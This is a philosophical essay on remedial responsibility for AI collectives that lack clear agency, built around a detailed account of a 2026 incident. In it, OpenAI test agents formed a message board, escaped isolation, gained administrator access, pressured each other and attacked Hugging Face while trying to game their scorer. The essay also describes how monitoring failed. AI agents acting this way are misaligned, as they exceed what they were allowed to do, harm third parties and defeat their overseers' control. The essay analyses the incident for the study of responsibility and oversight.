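# Forward-looking remedial responsibility for AI collectives that lack clear agency

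## Blame, remedy and groups that may not be agents

Remedial responsibility is a special obligation to put a bad situation right, and it can fall on a person or organisation that did nothing to bring it about. Philosophers have discussed the idea mostly in connection with poverty, historical injustice and the duties of states, but it has a newer use in artificial intelligence. Companies now run large numbers of AI agents, programs that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. An AI collective is a group of agents whose interactions can produce results that none of them would produce alone. When an AI collective does harm, it is often unclear whether the group is the kind of thing that can be blamed, and the people who built or ran the agents may not have foreseen the harm.

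In some ordinary cases, the person who must repair a harm is not the person to blame for it. In England, people who dump waste illegally on land, an offence known as fly-tipping, risk an unlimited fine or up to five years in prison. But the British government's guidance to councils, *Fly-tipping*, also allows a council to serve a notice requiring the occupier of the land to remove the waste. Hull City Council tells owners and occupiers that they must clear it "even if you did not deposit" it. Councils should investigate dumping on public land in their charge, and must record the details and costs in a national waste database.

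In this case the dumper is to blame for the heap, the occupier must clear it, and the council must keep watch for the next one. Blame can affect who pays in the end, because the council may try to recover its costs from the dumper. But if nobody ever identifies the dumper, the occupier must still clear the field and the council must still keep its records.

Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, and possibly blameworthy, for something that has happened. Forward-looking responsibility means being charged with bringing about or preventing a future state of affairs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a parent's care for a child and an employee's job. A parent can be responsible for a child without anyone having done wrong. Remedial responsibility is the part of forward-looking responsibility that concerns a situation already gone bad. The Stanford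 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) notes that some writers use "forward-looking" and "remedial" responsibility interchangeably. The distinction is useful, though, because watching over an unpolluted field is forward-looking but remedies nothing. The duty-holder is the person or organisation that has a forward-looking duty.

In a passage that Brooks quotes, the political philosopher David Miller gives a reason to think that even an innocent party can have remedial duties. He finds it morally intolerable to let remediable suffering continue, and concludes that where it exists, people must hold somebody responsible for relieving it. This argument rests on the need for relief, so it does not require the duty-holder to be at fault.

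Forward-looking responsibility also presupposes much less about its bearer than blame, which judges how someone chose and so presupposes a will that could have chosen better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its purpose is to distribute "moral labor", and a group can bear it without a collective mind or shared intentions, provided the group can do something in the world and take responsibility for making things happen. The duty-holder also has some latitude, since the duty is to see that a certain state of affairs comes about by any sensible means. Control still matters, though perhaps a different kind of control. Van de Poel and Sand ask what type of control blameworthiness, accountability and forward-looking responsibility each require. In the case of the field, the occupier had no control over the dumping but has a good deal over the clearing.

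According to the same encyclopedia entry, even this kind of responsibility works only with purposeful agents. A similar premise underlies the agency objection, which is the argument that only agents can have duties, so a group that is not an agent can have none.

### What blame requires

In *Group Responsibility*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) holds that an entity is fit to bear responsibility if and only if it meets three conditions. It must be a moral agent, meaning that it acts intentionally, can judge its own choices right or wrong, and can let those judgments guide it. It must have the information it needs to assess its choices, or at least reasonable access to that information. And it must choose freely, which for List requires at least that it has real alternatives and that its own intentions, rather than a reflex or spasm, make the difference to what it does. Most adults meet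 these conditions for blame most of the time. Some animals act on purpose but cannot ask whether what they are doing is wrong, which is why, List says, nobody holds them responsible.

An AI collective can lack the knowledge that blame requires because what it knows is scattered among its members. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) mentions the possibility that agents combine individually harmless capabilities to override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. Suppose that one agent lists a firm's servers, another writes a login script and a third schedules jobs. Each task looks innocent, and if nothing in the system puts the pieces together, the system nowhere contains the morally important fact that the tasks add up to a break-in. But if the agents had shared a log that any of them could search, one could fairly argue that the group had reasonable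 access to that fact and neglected it.

Control fails in a different sort of case. Jørgensen and colleagues also list the danger that competitive pressure may lead AI agents, each acting rationally, to exhaust a shared resource. Each agent could have taken less, but the depletion follows from many separate choices, and it is hard to point to any state of the group, as opposed to states of its members, that made the difference. Control is contested even for well-run human organisations. List and Philip Pettit argue that a group's control over its actions is no more mysterious than a person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is not enough to justify blaming a group, and that someone still has to explain what group control consists in. The objection seems fair, and it is stronger for AI collectives, which often lack the board meetings and signed decisions that make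 corporate control at least look familiar.

The remaining condition is an understanding of moral reasons. Current language models write fluently about right and wrong, but Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, thinks it unlikely that any AI technology yet meets the high threshold for moral agency. Even if the members met it, the group would not automatically do so. List sees no reason why an organised group could not have procedures for making moral judgments and acting on them, but adds that whether a given group has them depends entirely on its structure. A team of agents has something like these procedures if a reviewer's objection halts the work, but not if objections are posted in a chat log and ignored.

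### When a group counts as an agent

Moral agency builds on plain agency, and here the requirements are much lighter. A group agent is a group that itself has beliefs and goals, in a functional sense, and acts on them. List and Pettit stated the conditions in 2011, and List repeats them in his later work:

- Representation: the entity has states that encode how things are.
- Motivation: it has states that encode how it would like things to be.
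- Action: it responds to information from its environment and acts on it in pursuit of its goals, in line with its beliefs.

These conditions don't mention consciousness or people, so even a thermostat can meet them. It registers the temperature, has a target, and switches the heating on or off to reach it. List accepts this and places agents on a spectrum from the very simple to the very complex. He argues that we should take group agents to be real, rather than a manner of speaking, because the social sciences cannot do without them. Economists explain firms as pursuing profit, and some theories of international relations explain states as pursuing their interests. If such explanations are indispensable, he argues, there is at least a presumption that the agency is real.

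Manuel Velasquez denies this, and Fourie regards his objection as the strongest sustained one. He holds that only conscious minds literally have intentions, so a corporation has them only "as if", and every corporate act originates in some member. If the members of an AI collective also lack conscious minds, its acts may not be able to originate in any of them. A follower of Velasquez would then have to look for the source of those acts among the people outside the group who designed, deployed or instructed the agents.

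Peter French's work on corporations offers a more practical way to sort groups. French describes an aggregate as "merely a collection of people". He calls an organised group a conglomerate, and its identity is more than the combined identities of its members. It has mechanisms for choosing a course of action on rational grounds, enforced standards of conduct stricter than those of the wider community, and defined roles through which individuals exercise powers. French also stresses the internal decision structure, the organisation chart and decision rules that turn individuals' acts and intentions into a corporate decision. List draws much the same contrast between a company and a crowd of pedestrians caught in a freak stampede.

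AI systems can sit near either pole. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes fully automated corporations, whose goals and picture of the world might differ from those of the agents inside them. If such a firm had a planning agent, a budget, standing objectives and a checker that can reject work, it would have most of French's features and would plausibly satisfy List and Pettit's criteria. The agents that drain a shared resource are near the other pole. They may belong to owners who have never heard of one another, they follow no common rule, and saying that the group "wanted" the resource gone would explain nothing.

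Many real systems are somewhere in the middle, because features that usually occur together in a corporation can occur separately in software. Agents may share a memory, and so something like beliefs, while pursuing different goals. They may have assigned roles that nothing enforces. A system can also pursue a goal as a whole with hardly any organisation. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss a common design for learning systems in which one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, picks the actions that the critic rates highly. The critic aims only at accurate predictions and the actor only at high ratings, yet together they behave as though they aimed at the reward itself. On the paper's behavioural test, a group is a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. Because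 prediction can be more or less successful, collective agency on this test comes in degrees. They measured it for different voting rules and found that some rules make a set of voters more like a single agent than others do.

It can also be unclear where a group of AIs begins and ends, whereas a human committee has a membership list. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but describes how hard this is to apply. It gives the example of a system in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and a Chinese open-source project work together, and asks whether to count model types, running copies or shared goals.

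A borderline collective is an AI collective that meets some conditions of group agency but fails or only partly meets others. About 1,200 agents used a message board around the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). That board may be a borderline collective, since *The Hermon Moment* (2026) describes it as a source of constraints and reasons for its users without claiming that it meets every criterion of corporate agency.

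### The responsibility gap

The worry that nobody may be to blame for what a machine does predates these systems. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as specified, the operator is responsible for the consequences; otherwise, the manufacturer is. A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules as it runs. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that particular behaviour. He concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and these cases make up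 the responsibility gap.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) explains that the term is also used for outcomes of group decisions for which no individual member is responsible. List gives the example of a court with three judges. A defendant is liable only if he did the act, the contract forbade it, and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so all three think the defendant is not liable. But each point has a two-to-one majority, so a court that votes point by point and derives its verdict from the results will find him liable. Three AI agents that check a transaction by the same procedure could approve it even though each would refuse if asked directly.

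List's real case is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the operating company extremely sloppy about safety, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List would close such gaps in responsibility by holding the company itself responsible, and would refuse operating licences to powerful groups that cannot show they are fit to bear responsibility. But he does not argue that a responsible group must exist just because a gap would be undesirable. The freak stampede was an accident, with no responsible group and no responsibility gap.

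The two kinds of gap can coincide in AI collectives, because the machines learn and the harm arises from many small contributions. The people behind them may also be hard to reach. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent may keep running after its owner dies, or that its controller may hide behind anonymous shell companies. *The Hermon Moment* warns that a visible leader may attract blame without being the main source of what the group did, so it is not safe to settle on the most conspicuous agent. List's remedy is available only where the group is an agent, which is still in dispute for a borderline collective.

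Forward-looking duties fall on somebody able to change a state of affairs that needs changing, so they can apply to a person or organisation that meets none of the conditions of blame for the harm. These duties do not fill the gap in blame, but repair can begin while that gap remains.

People may dispute for years whether a borderline collective is an agent, and the question may have no definite answer. Can they still decide who must repair the harm and who must guard against further harm without settling that question?

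## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and who repaired the damage

In July 2026 a group of AI agents left the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies had damage to repair, and for several days Hugging Face worked without knowing whose agents had caused it. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026), which reconstructs what the agents did and what reasons they gave. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research.

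### An unplanned message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, gave each its own task and meant them to work separately. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on such a task left a request for help where other agents could read it, and the replies grew into a message board. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

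About 95% of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate. Its staff later reviewed the training records and found rare cases in which agents without a collaboration tool had worked together through improvised channels. The agents' readiness to form a group therefore came from the model and existed before this group did.

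According to Wijk and colleagues, agents on the board at first mostly asked one another questions. Later they mostly traded information and ideas, and agents that happened to have the same task formed teams. Then dozens or hundreds of agents worked together on larger projects whose results would help them all. The attack grew out of one of these projects, because the agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the test would score them. Some of the results were probably beyond any single agent of similar ability, however long it ran, so the group counts as an AI collective in the sense used here.

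One agent became the busiest coordinator. It arrived about ten hours after the board began and received a dossier of the work so far from the board's founder. It then sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those sent while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that started with this coordinator. Other agents, however, were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face.

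The agents also developed conventions for claiming shared resources and asking one another to pause, using words such as HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP. During the attack, one agent asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared a step, and others wrote in their reasoning that they should respect the request and wait for its permission.

Some projects depended on agents willing to run experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, so that the "collective" could learn from the result. The busiest coordinator appointed recruiters, which searched for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One recruiter argued that its target had no score left to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. *The Hermon Moment* describes a recruited agent that promised to take part, reasoning that "We should obey collective", and then tried to delay. After another agent reminded it of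 its commitment, it decided to keep its word.

### Testing the group for agency

Of the three conditions that List and Pettit set for a group agent, representation is the easiest to find here. The board stored findings that outlasted the agents who posted them. It also stored the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, explains that the company's version of the scorer made no such check. In many cases agents kept working on the intrusion for days because of this belief, and gained nothing by it. Several agents had read the same paper about the test, so they could have held the belief separately, but others picked it up from the board, and it's hard to explain what the group did without mentioning it.

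The evidence on motivation is more mixed. Most of the agents wanted to pass their own tasks, and a general way past the scorer would have helped each of them, so the group's goal might be no more than many similar individual goals. The agents that gave up their own tasks don't fit that explanation very well, but the recruiters looked for agents that had little to lose, so these agents sacrificed less than it sounds.

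In its actions, the group looked most like a single agent on 11 July. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined the attack. One agent noted that it had no authority to harm real systems and paused, but it carried on after another posted GO with a six-minute deadline. Agents also ignored requests to pause and got in the way of one another's work. Some read the board, judged the conduct on it unethical and left. A few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. On Jørgensen and colleagues' predictive test, the group would probably have scored well on the afternoon of 11 July and worse the next morning. By then many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators of the attack that the investigators could identify.

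The group even had part of a procedure for making moral judgments. An agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, raised an ethical concern, and asked the team for consent or a veto. The suggestion was refused. But when agents objected to the intrusion itself, most of them left and the rest of the group continued.

In *The Hermon Moment*, Alexei Grinbaum calls what the agents had made the Board, with a capital letter to distinguish it from the software that stored the messages. Nobody designed it, it survived the departure of individual agents, and it contained different roles. Grinbaum compares it to queues and markets, which exist only through what individuals do but also constrain them. He therefore places the Board between a statistical aggregate and a corporate agent. It had porous boundaries, a changing membership, no unified way of making decisions, and no institution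 through which anyone could hold it responsible.

The group's boundaries are porous. It could include all 1,200 agents that used the board or only the 700 that joined the attack, and it's unclear how to treat those that read the messages but did not take part. Some agents also communicated through other channels. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained access to OpenAI's systems with material that the earlier agents had left behind, and it's unclear whether these later agents belonged to the group.

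Some of the evidence for a well-organised group may be overstated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. The counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than the impression of a disciplined organisation. On the whole, the Board fits the description of a borderline collective, with a good deal of representation, some common motivation, and intermittent joint action.

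### Repair before attribution

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July and disclosed it on the 16th. By then, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had closed the weaknesses that let the intruder in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It had also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution and apologised for any disruption. The company could tell that an autonomous system of agents had attacked it, but not which model powered the agents or who was running them. It was in a similar position to the occupier of a field who finds somebody else's rubbish there, except that weaknesses in its own systems had let the intruder in.

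Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company then ran an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own machines. So the firms that sell the strongest models can affect how fast a victim repairs a harm, whoever caused it.

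OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the incident on 17 July, as a customer worried that the intruder might have reached its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its own research network. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved and told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up. The companies compared notes and found that they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

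OpenAI's own repairs took longer. On 20 July its responders stopped the test, disabled the 311 storage areas the agents had used to communicate and deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down all work on that family of research models, but it found one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack and of the models derived from it. It also reported flaws in the storage software to the supplier, JFrog, and helped test the patches.

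Each party therefore did the part of the work it had the access to do. Only Hugging Face could rebuild its servers. It could not stop the agents, which were still active inside OpenAI's network three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure. OpenAI could stop them, but only once its staff had noticed them. JFrog had to correct its product for its other customers. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration.

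None of these steps depended on whether the Board was an agent. The responders needed to know which accounts, runs and models to shut down, and they could find that out without a theory of group agency. Blaming the group would also have come too late for many of its members, whose runs had ended about a week before anyone at OpenAI connected them with Hugging Face.

### The warnings of May and June

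OpenAI could have acted sooner. Agents had been leaving notes for one another during training since 12 May, and in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the storage service and took it offline. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the board. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and within two days the agents had a new board.

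The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is fair, but "OpenAI" here covers several groups that had seen different things. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, or did not see what the agents' communication meant. Yet the responders of 27 June had known about the board for more than a week, and another team had seen one a month earlier. The problem of scattered knowledge thus recurs in a human organisation, where the people with the authority to halt the tests lacked some of the facts that others in the company had.

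The team that saw the first of these signals in May had a duty at least to report it. The on-call staff had a stronger duty, because their advice decided whether the run went on and they already knew of a serious problem, that agents supposed to be isolated were talking to one another and probing the network. In their defence, stopping a large test is expensive, and monitoring tools raise many false alarms. The company had the hardest duty to fulfil, which was to make sure that what one team knew reached another team with the power to stop the run. Being best placed to act requires access, knowledge, authority and the ability to act without much sacrifice, and in June OpenAI had divided these among different people.

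OpenAI's wording on this point is inconsistent. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it writes that they "should have". By writing "should", OpenAI concedes that it had a duty to act and not only the ability.

### What OpenAI promised

The plan in OpenAI's technical report has four parts:

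- Security: tighter isolation for risky work, with several independent barriers and continual testing of them.
- Monitoring: automated review of the models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing.
- Alignment: training that rewards an agent for stopping safely when a task is broken, and teaches it to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.
- Incident response: clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a run.

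The monitoring part contains two half-hour rules. The first sets a target for the system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Under the second, people who receive a serious alert, at any time of day, are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Doubt about what the agents are doing thus becomes a reason to pause them. Had this rule been in force on 27 June, the responders would have had to stop the run, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real.

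OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company evaluated the monitors on an incident it already understood, after improving them with hindsight. It had similar monitors before July but wasn't running them on these tests.

OpenAI takes a similar approach in a product for its customers. The documentation for *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the system can stop a conversation when it detects a potential problem with an agent's actions. A flag means that somebody should review those actions, but it does not establish that the user broke a rule or that the agent went against its instructions. The measure is purely forward-looking, since the system stops the conversation and leaves the question of fault open.

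Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt can't judge the plan because they agreed with OpenAI to exclude remediation, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach from their investigation. They took no payment from OpenAI, but it could redact non-public information from their account. Fortune (2026) reported criticism of the arrangement, noting that OpenAI had set the terms and that the review covered little more than the week of the breach. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue had requested $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and the release of the details of the attack. The August reports partly met the second request, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI had still left matters undisclosed, and several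 state attorneys general were pressing for more.

### After August

OpenAI began carrying out parts of the plan before publishing all of it. By 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and suspended many research jobs until they could meet a tougher security standard. On 26 August it announced that it now required monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It was still building tools to halt tests across the whole organisation and to end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert.

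More damage came to light on 9 September, when Fortune (2026) described traces of the agents on further websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July. OpenAI said in early September that it was "past time" for standards on sharing such incidents (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing model misbehaviour, along with six reports of other cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues.

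By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Its staff were reviewing old agent activity month by month, working backwards from July. They had found 53 cases in which agents had posted users' images to unlisted addresses on image-hosting sites, and the hosts had helped remove most of them. OpenAI also reported that it had improved its training and testing, strengthened its defences against data leaks and added monitoring. These statements suggest that OpenAI was carrying out the plan, but they come from the company itself, and the METR and Redwood investigators had no mandate to check them.

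In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first treated the July intrusion mainly as a security issue and later came to see it as a result of misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways it had not intended. This change also gave OpenAI a reason to notify owners and help with the clean-up when the harm was not a security breach, such as when agents filled a stranger's website with messages. OpenAI widened its duties by reclassifying the harm, without having to settle the nature of the group.

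### When the owner is unknown

The July repairs went fairly smoothly in part because one company ran all the agents. Once OpenAI had recognised them as its own, it could end every run, lock away the model and search the records. Anthropic, which reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had also breached real systems, could probably do the same. If a collective's members belonged to many owners, no single owner could do this for all of them, and the Hugging Face case gives no evidence about how the owners would share the work.

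The case also leaves open how much one must understand about a group to stop it for good. The 5 July rebuild repaired the storage service competently, but it did not keep the agents apart for even a week. The people in charge had not realized that the agents sought one another out. This was a fact about the group that fixing one server at a time would not have revealed, though they could have learned it without deciding whether the group was itself an agent. It is harder to say whether a lasting remedy also requires a view on agency.

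An earlier episode suggests what happens when the agents' owner is unknown. In late May agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. According to Simon Willison's timeline, a human moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week, while moderators kept deleting pages. The activity stopped on 22 June. Fortune reported that it ended abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers who uncovered the episode took as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If they are right, some people at OpenAI had another warning more than two weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

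OpenAI did not disclose the episode at the time. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the company later distinguished the "wiki incident" from the July attack, which it had disclosed within a day because it regarded that attack as a traditional security incident. Satter and Seetharaman reported that the company did not say why it had kept the wiki activity quiet for months. The moderators had cleaned up a mess others had made, as an occupier does with dumped waste, and they had no way of finding out whom to ask to stop it.

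## Whether a group that is not an agent can have duties

The moderators of the German wiki had nobody to ask to stop the edits. They might still have thought that the agents, taken together, ought to stop. Such a duty would belong to the group itself, and it would be useful when nobody can find an owner. The agency objection rules it out for any group that is not an agent. In full, the objection runs:

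1. A duty must be able to guide whoever has it.
2. A duty can guide only something that can make decisions.
3. A group that is not an agent cannot make decisions.
4. Therefore a group that is not an agent cannot have duties.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks that such a group can have duties must reject at least one of its premises. Some philosophers reach the same conclusion from the principle that "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. They add that only agents can act in the relevant sense, so only agents can have duties. The debate has mostly concerned humanity as a whole, which has many members who could do something about poverty or climate change but no way to make decisions as a group. In this debate, "duty" and "obligation" mean much the same, and both refer to forward-looking responsibility.

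### Wringe's replies

In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), Bill Wringe argues that humanity can have an obligation to see that everyone's basic needs are met, even though it is not an agent. He accepts that a claim about an obligation must have an addressee, someone whose conduct or attitudes could change if they accepted it, but he denies that the addressee must be the one who has the obligation. Suppose that young children at a theatre ought not to make a lot of noise. It is no use reasoning with a toddler about this, so the addressees are the parents. Besides being quiet themselves, the parents must make sure the children are not too noisy, and do something about it if they are.

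Wringe treats groups in the same way. One might hold that in 1945 the German people had an obligation to bring members of the Nazi regime to justice, although after the Allied victory no German body could do it. No individual could do it either, because holding somebody legally liable requires a legal system. But individuals could help to set up a state with a just legal system, and the collective obligation gave them at least some obligation to do so. Wringe admits that it will often be unclear which member has to do what, but replies that people in complicated moral situations spend a lot of their time working that out anyway.

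In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (2013), Anne Schwenkenbecher objects that nobody can have a duty that somebody else do something. Parents can have a duty to teach their children respect, but not a duty to ensure that the children comply perfectly. She also thinks that Wringe conflates the group's duty to put the situation right with the members' duties to contribute. In *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations* (2014), Wringe answers that the two are distinct but that the group's duty grounds the members' duties. We cite the group's obligation to explain why a member has to help organise the group.

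This answers the charge of confusion, but it does not show that the group has an obligation. The disturbance to the audience and the parents' power to prevent it seem enough to explain the parents' duty. If so, the claim that the children have an obligation is not needed to explain it.

The principle that "ought implies can" raises a separate objection to such duties. Holly Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What ‘We’?*, argues that the "can" in this principle concerns agency. A student whose flatmate has locked her in the bathroom has a good excuse for missing a protest, even though no law of nature prevents her from being there. Being able to do something in this sense means being likely to succeed if one tries, and it is hard to say what it would mean for an uncoordinated group to try.

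Wringe first answered that a group that could become an agent already has the relevant ability to do what it could do as one. Similarly, someone with no cash must still repay a loan if he can go to the bank. In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* (2020) he goes further, arguing that people can do things together without ever becoming a collective agent. He imagines a boat sinking close to land, with some passengers who can swim and some who plainly cannot. The crew could bring the non-swimmers ashore if the swimmers got out, but no swimmer could save the boat alone, and there is no time to set up a procedure for deciding. Suppose the swimmers stay aboard and the others drown. The swimmers cannot plead that they were unable to save anybody because they were not a collective agent. They were able to do it together.

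The boat example is better evidence for a collective sense of "can" than for a collective obligation. Wringe himself calls the collective obligation an attractive but not compulsory explanation of why each swimmer must jump. Lawford-Smith accepts that a demand on a group can be shorthand for a demand on every member when each contribution makes things better. The boat may be such a case if each swimmer who leaves lightens it. The example would challenge her view more if a swimmer's leaving were useless unless most of the others left too.

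Felix Pinkert also thinks that groups without agency can have abilities, but only if one pattern of action stands out and each member believes she needs to do her part in it. Wringe rejects this condition, using the example of rescuers who save a drowning crew one person at a time, hoping at each stage that the next step will work but never believing that they can save everybody. He adds that under Pinkert's condition a person could reduce a group's obligations by spreading pessimism, since members who had lost faith in a solution would no longer have to attempt it.

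His latest paper on the subject is *What can we do? Collective ability, and co-agential capacity* (2026), in *Philosophical Studies*. The abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, mentions a counterexample to the claim that only collective agents have abilities as groups. It also describes weaker conditions that a group must meet and introduces "co-agential attunement". The term suggests that the members must stand in some relation to one another. Agents that read a common message board would meet such a condition more easily than agents that drain a shared resource without knowing of one another.

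### Abilities without obligations

Stephanie Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations* (2023), agrees with Wringe about abilities and disagrees with him about obligations. She has three reasons for thinking that a group can have an ability of its own without being an agent:

- Relations between members: when a mob stormed the US Capitol, each rioter could play a part, but nobody could make the others act in step. Only the mob could do that.
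- Many ways of being realised: if one person could no longer afford to fly and another learned to cut down trees, humanity would still be able to make the planet uninhabitable.
- Explanation: the buyers and sellers in a market together produce a standard price for milk. A list of what each of them could do explains the price less well than an ability of the whole group.

On her definition, a group that is not an agent can produce an outcome if and only if each member is able to behave in a way that is part of a group-wide pattern that will robustly secure the outcome. "Robustly" excludes flukes. Fifty philosophers might all hit the bull's eye at darts tonight, but they are not able to do so as a group, because in most similar situations somebody would miss.

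The three reasons might seem to apply equally to a volcano, which also produces its effects through complicated relations among its parts. Yet nobody credits a volcano with abilities in this sense. Collins replies that it matters whether an outcome came about through agency. If we find a gap in a forest, we want to know whether it is a quirk of nature or thousands of walkers wore it over the years. The walkers' behaviour, unlike the trees' growth, comes from intentions and choices. If AI agents have goals and act on them in the functional sense, her argument also applies to them, so the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had abilities as a group.

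A more serious difficulty is that groups come to have abilities very easily. Collins describes two journalists who each know half of a scandal and could together bring down a government. If a third who knows nothing joins them, the three can still do it, because the third only has to stay out of the way. For the same reason, all of humanity can do it. Collins accepts this result and says only that it may be pointless to mention it. But then a group's ability to prevent a harm is a poor guide to who should prevent it. Maike Albertzart, in *Joint abilities* (2025), objects to the whole approach on the ground that an ability relates an agent to an action. She regards a joint ability as a relation between two or more agents. Her proposal is still compatible with the idea that people can do together what none of them can do alone.

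Obligations are different, according to Collins, because their function is to guide action. Her argument begins with the things people do when they require something of one another, such as giving orders, making requests and signing contracts. We do these things with adults, companies and states, but not with infants or volcanoes. If a creature could not make decisions but could happen to behave as morality requires, we would try to cause it to behave that way. We would not say that it had an obligation, and if it failed we would not expect an apology or compensation from it. She takes this as a sign that it never had the obligation, since someone we merely excuse usually still owes something like an apology or compensation.

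Collins then considers three ways in which a group that is not an agent might seem to decide, and rejects each. First, all its members might make the same decision. But each has the final say over her own decision, and "humanity decided" explains nothing that "each human decided" does not. Second, the members might argue until they agree, as on an internet forum. But even someone who announces that she will do whatever the others do has not handed her choice to the forum, because she is following what many individuals decide for themselves. Third, the members might exchange conditional promises, such as "I'll go for a walk if you will". Collins replies that a chain of messages can cause behaviour without being a decision. If two people made a group decision whenever their choices jointly caused what one of them does, a driver who resolves to turn left if the car ahead does would be making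 a group decision with a stranger.

The forum case fits the message board of July 2026 fairly well. The recruited agent that thought it should obey the collective was obeying other agents, which had decided for themselves. The conventions about VETO and HOLD come closer to a group decision, because a rule that one veto stops a step would settle what the group does. But the agents often ignored requests to pause.

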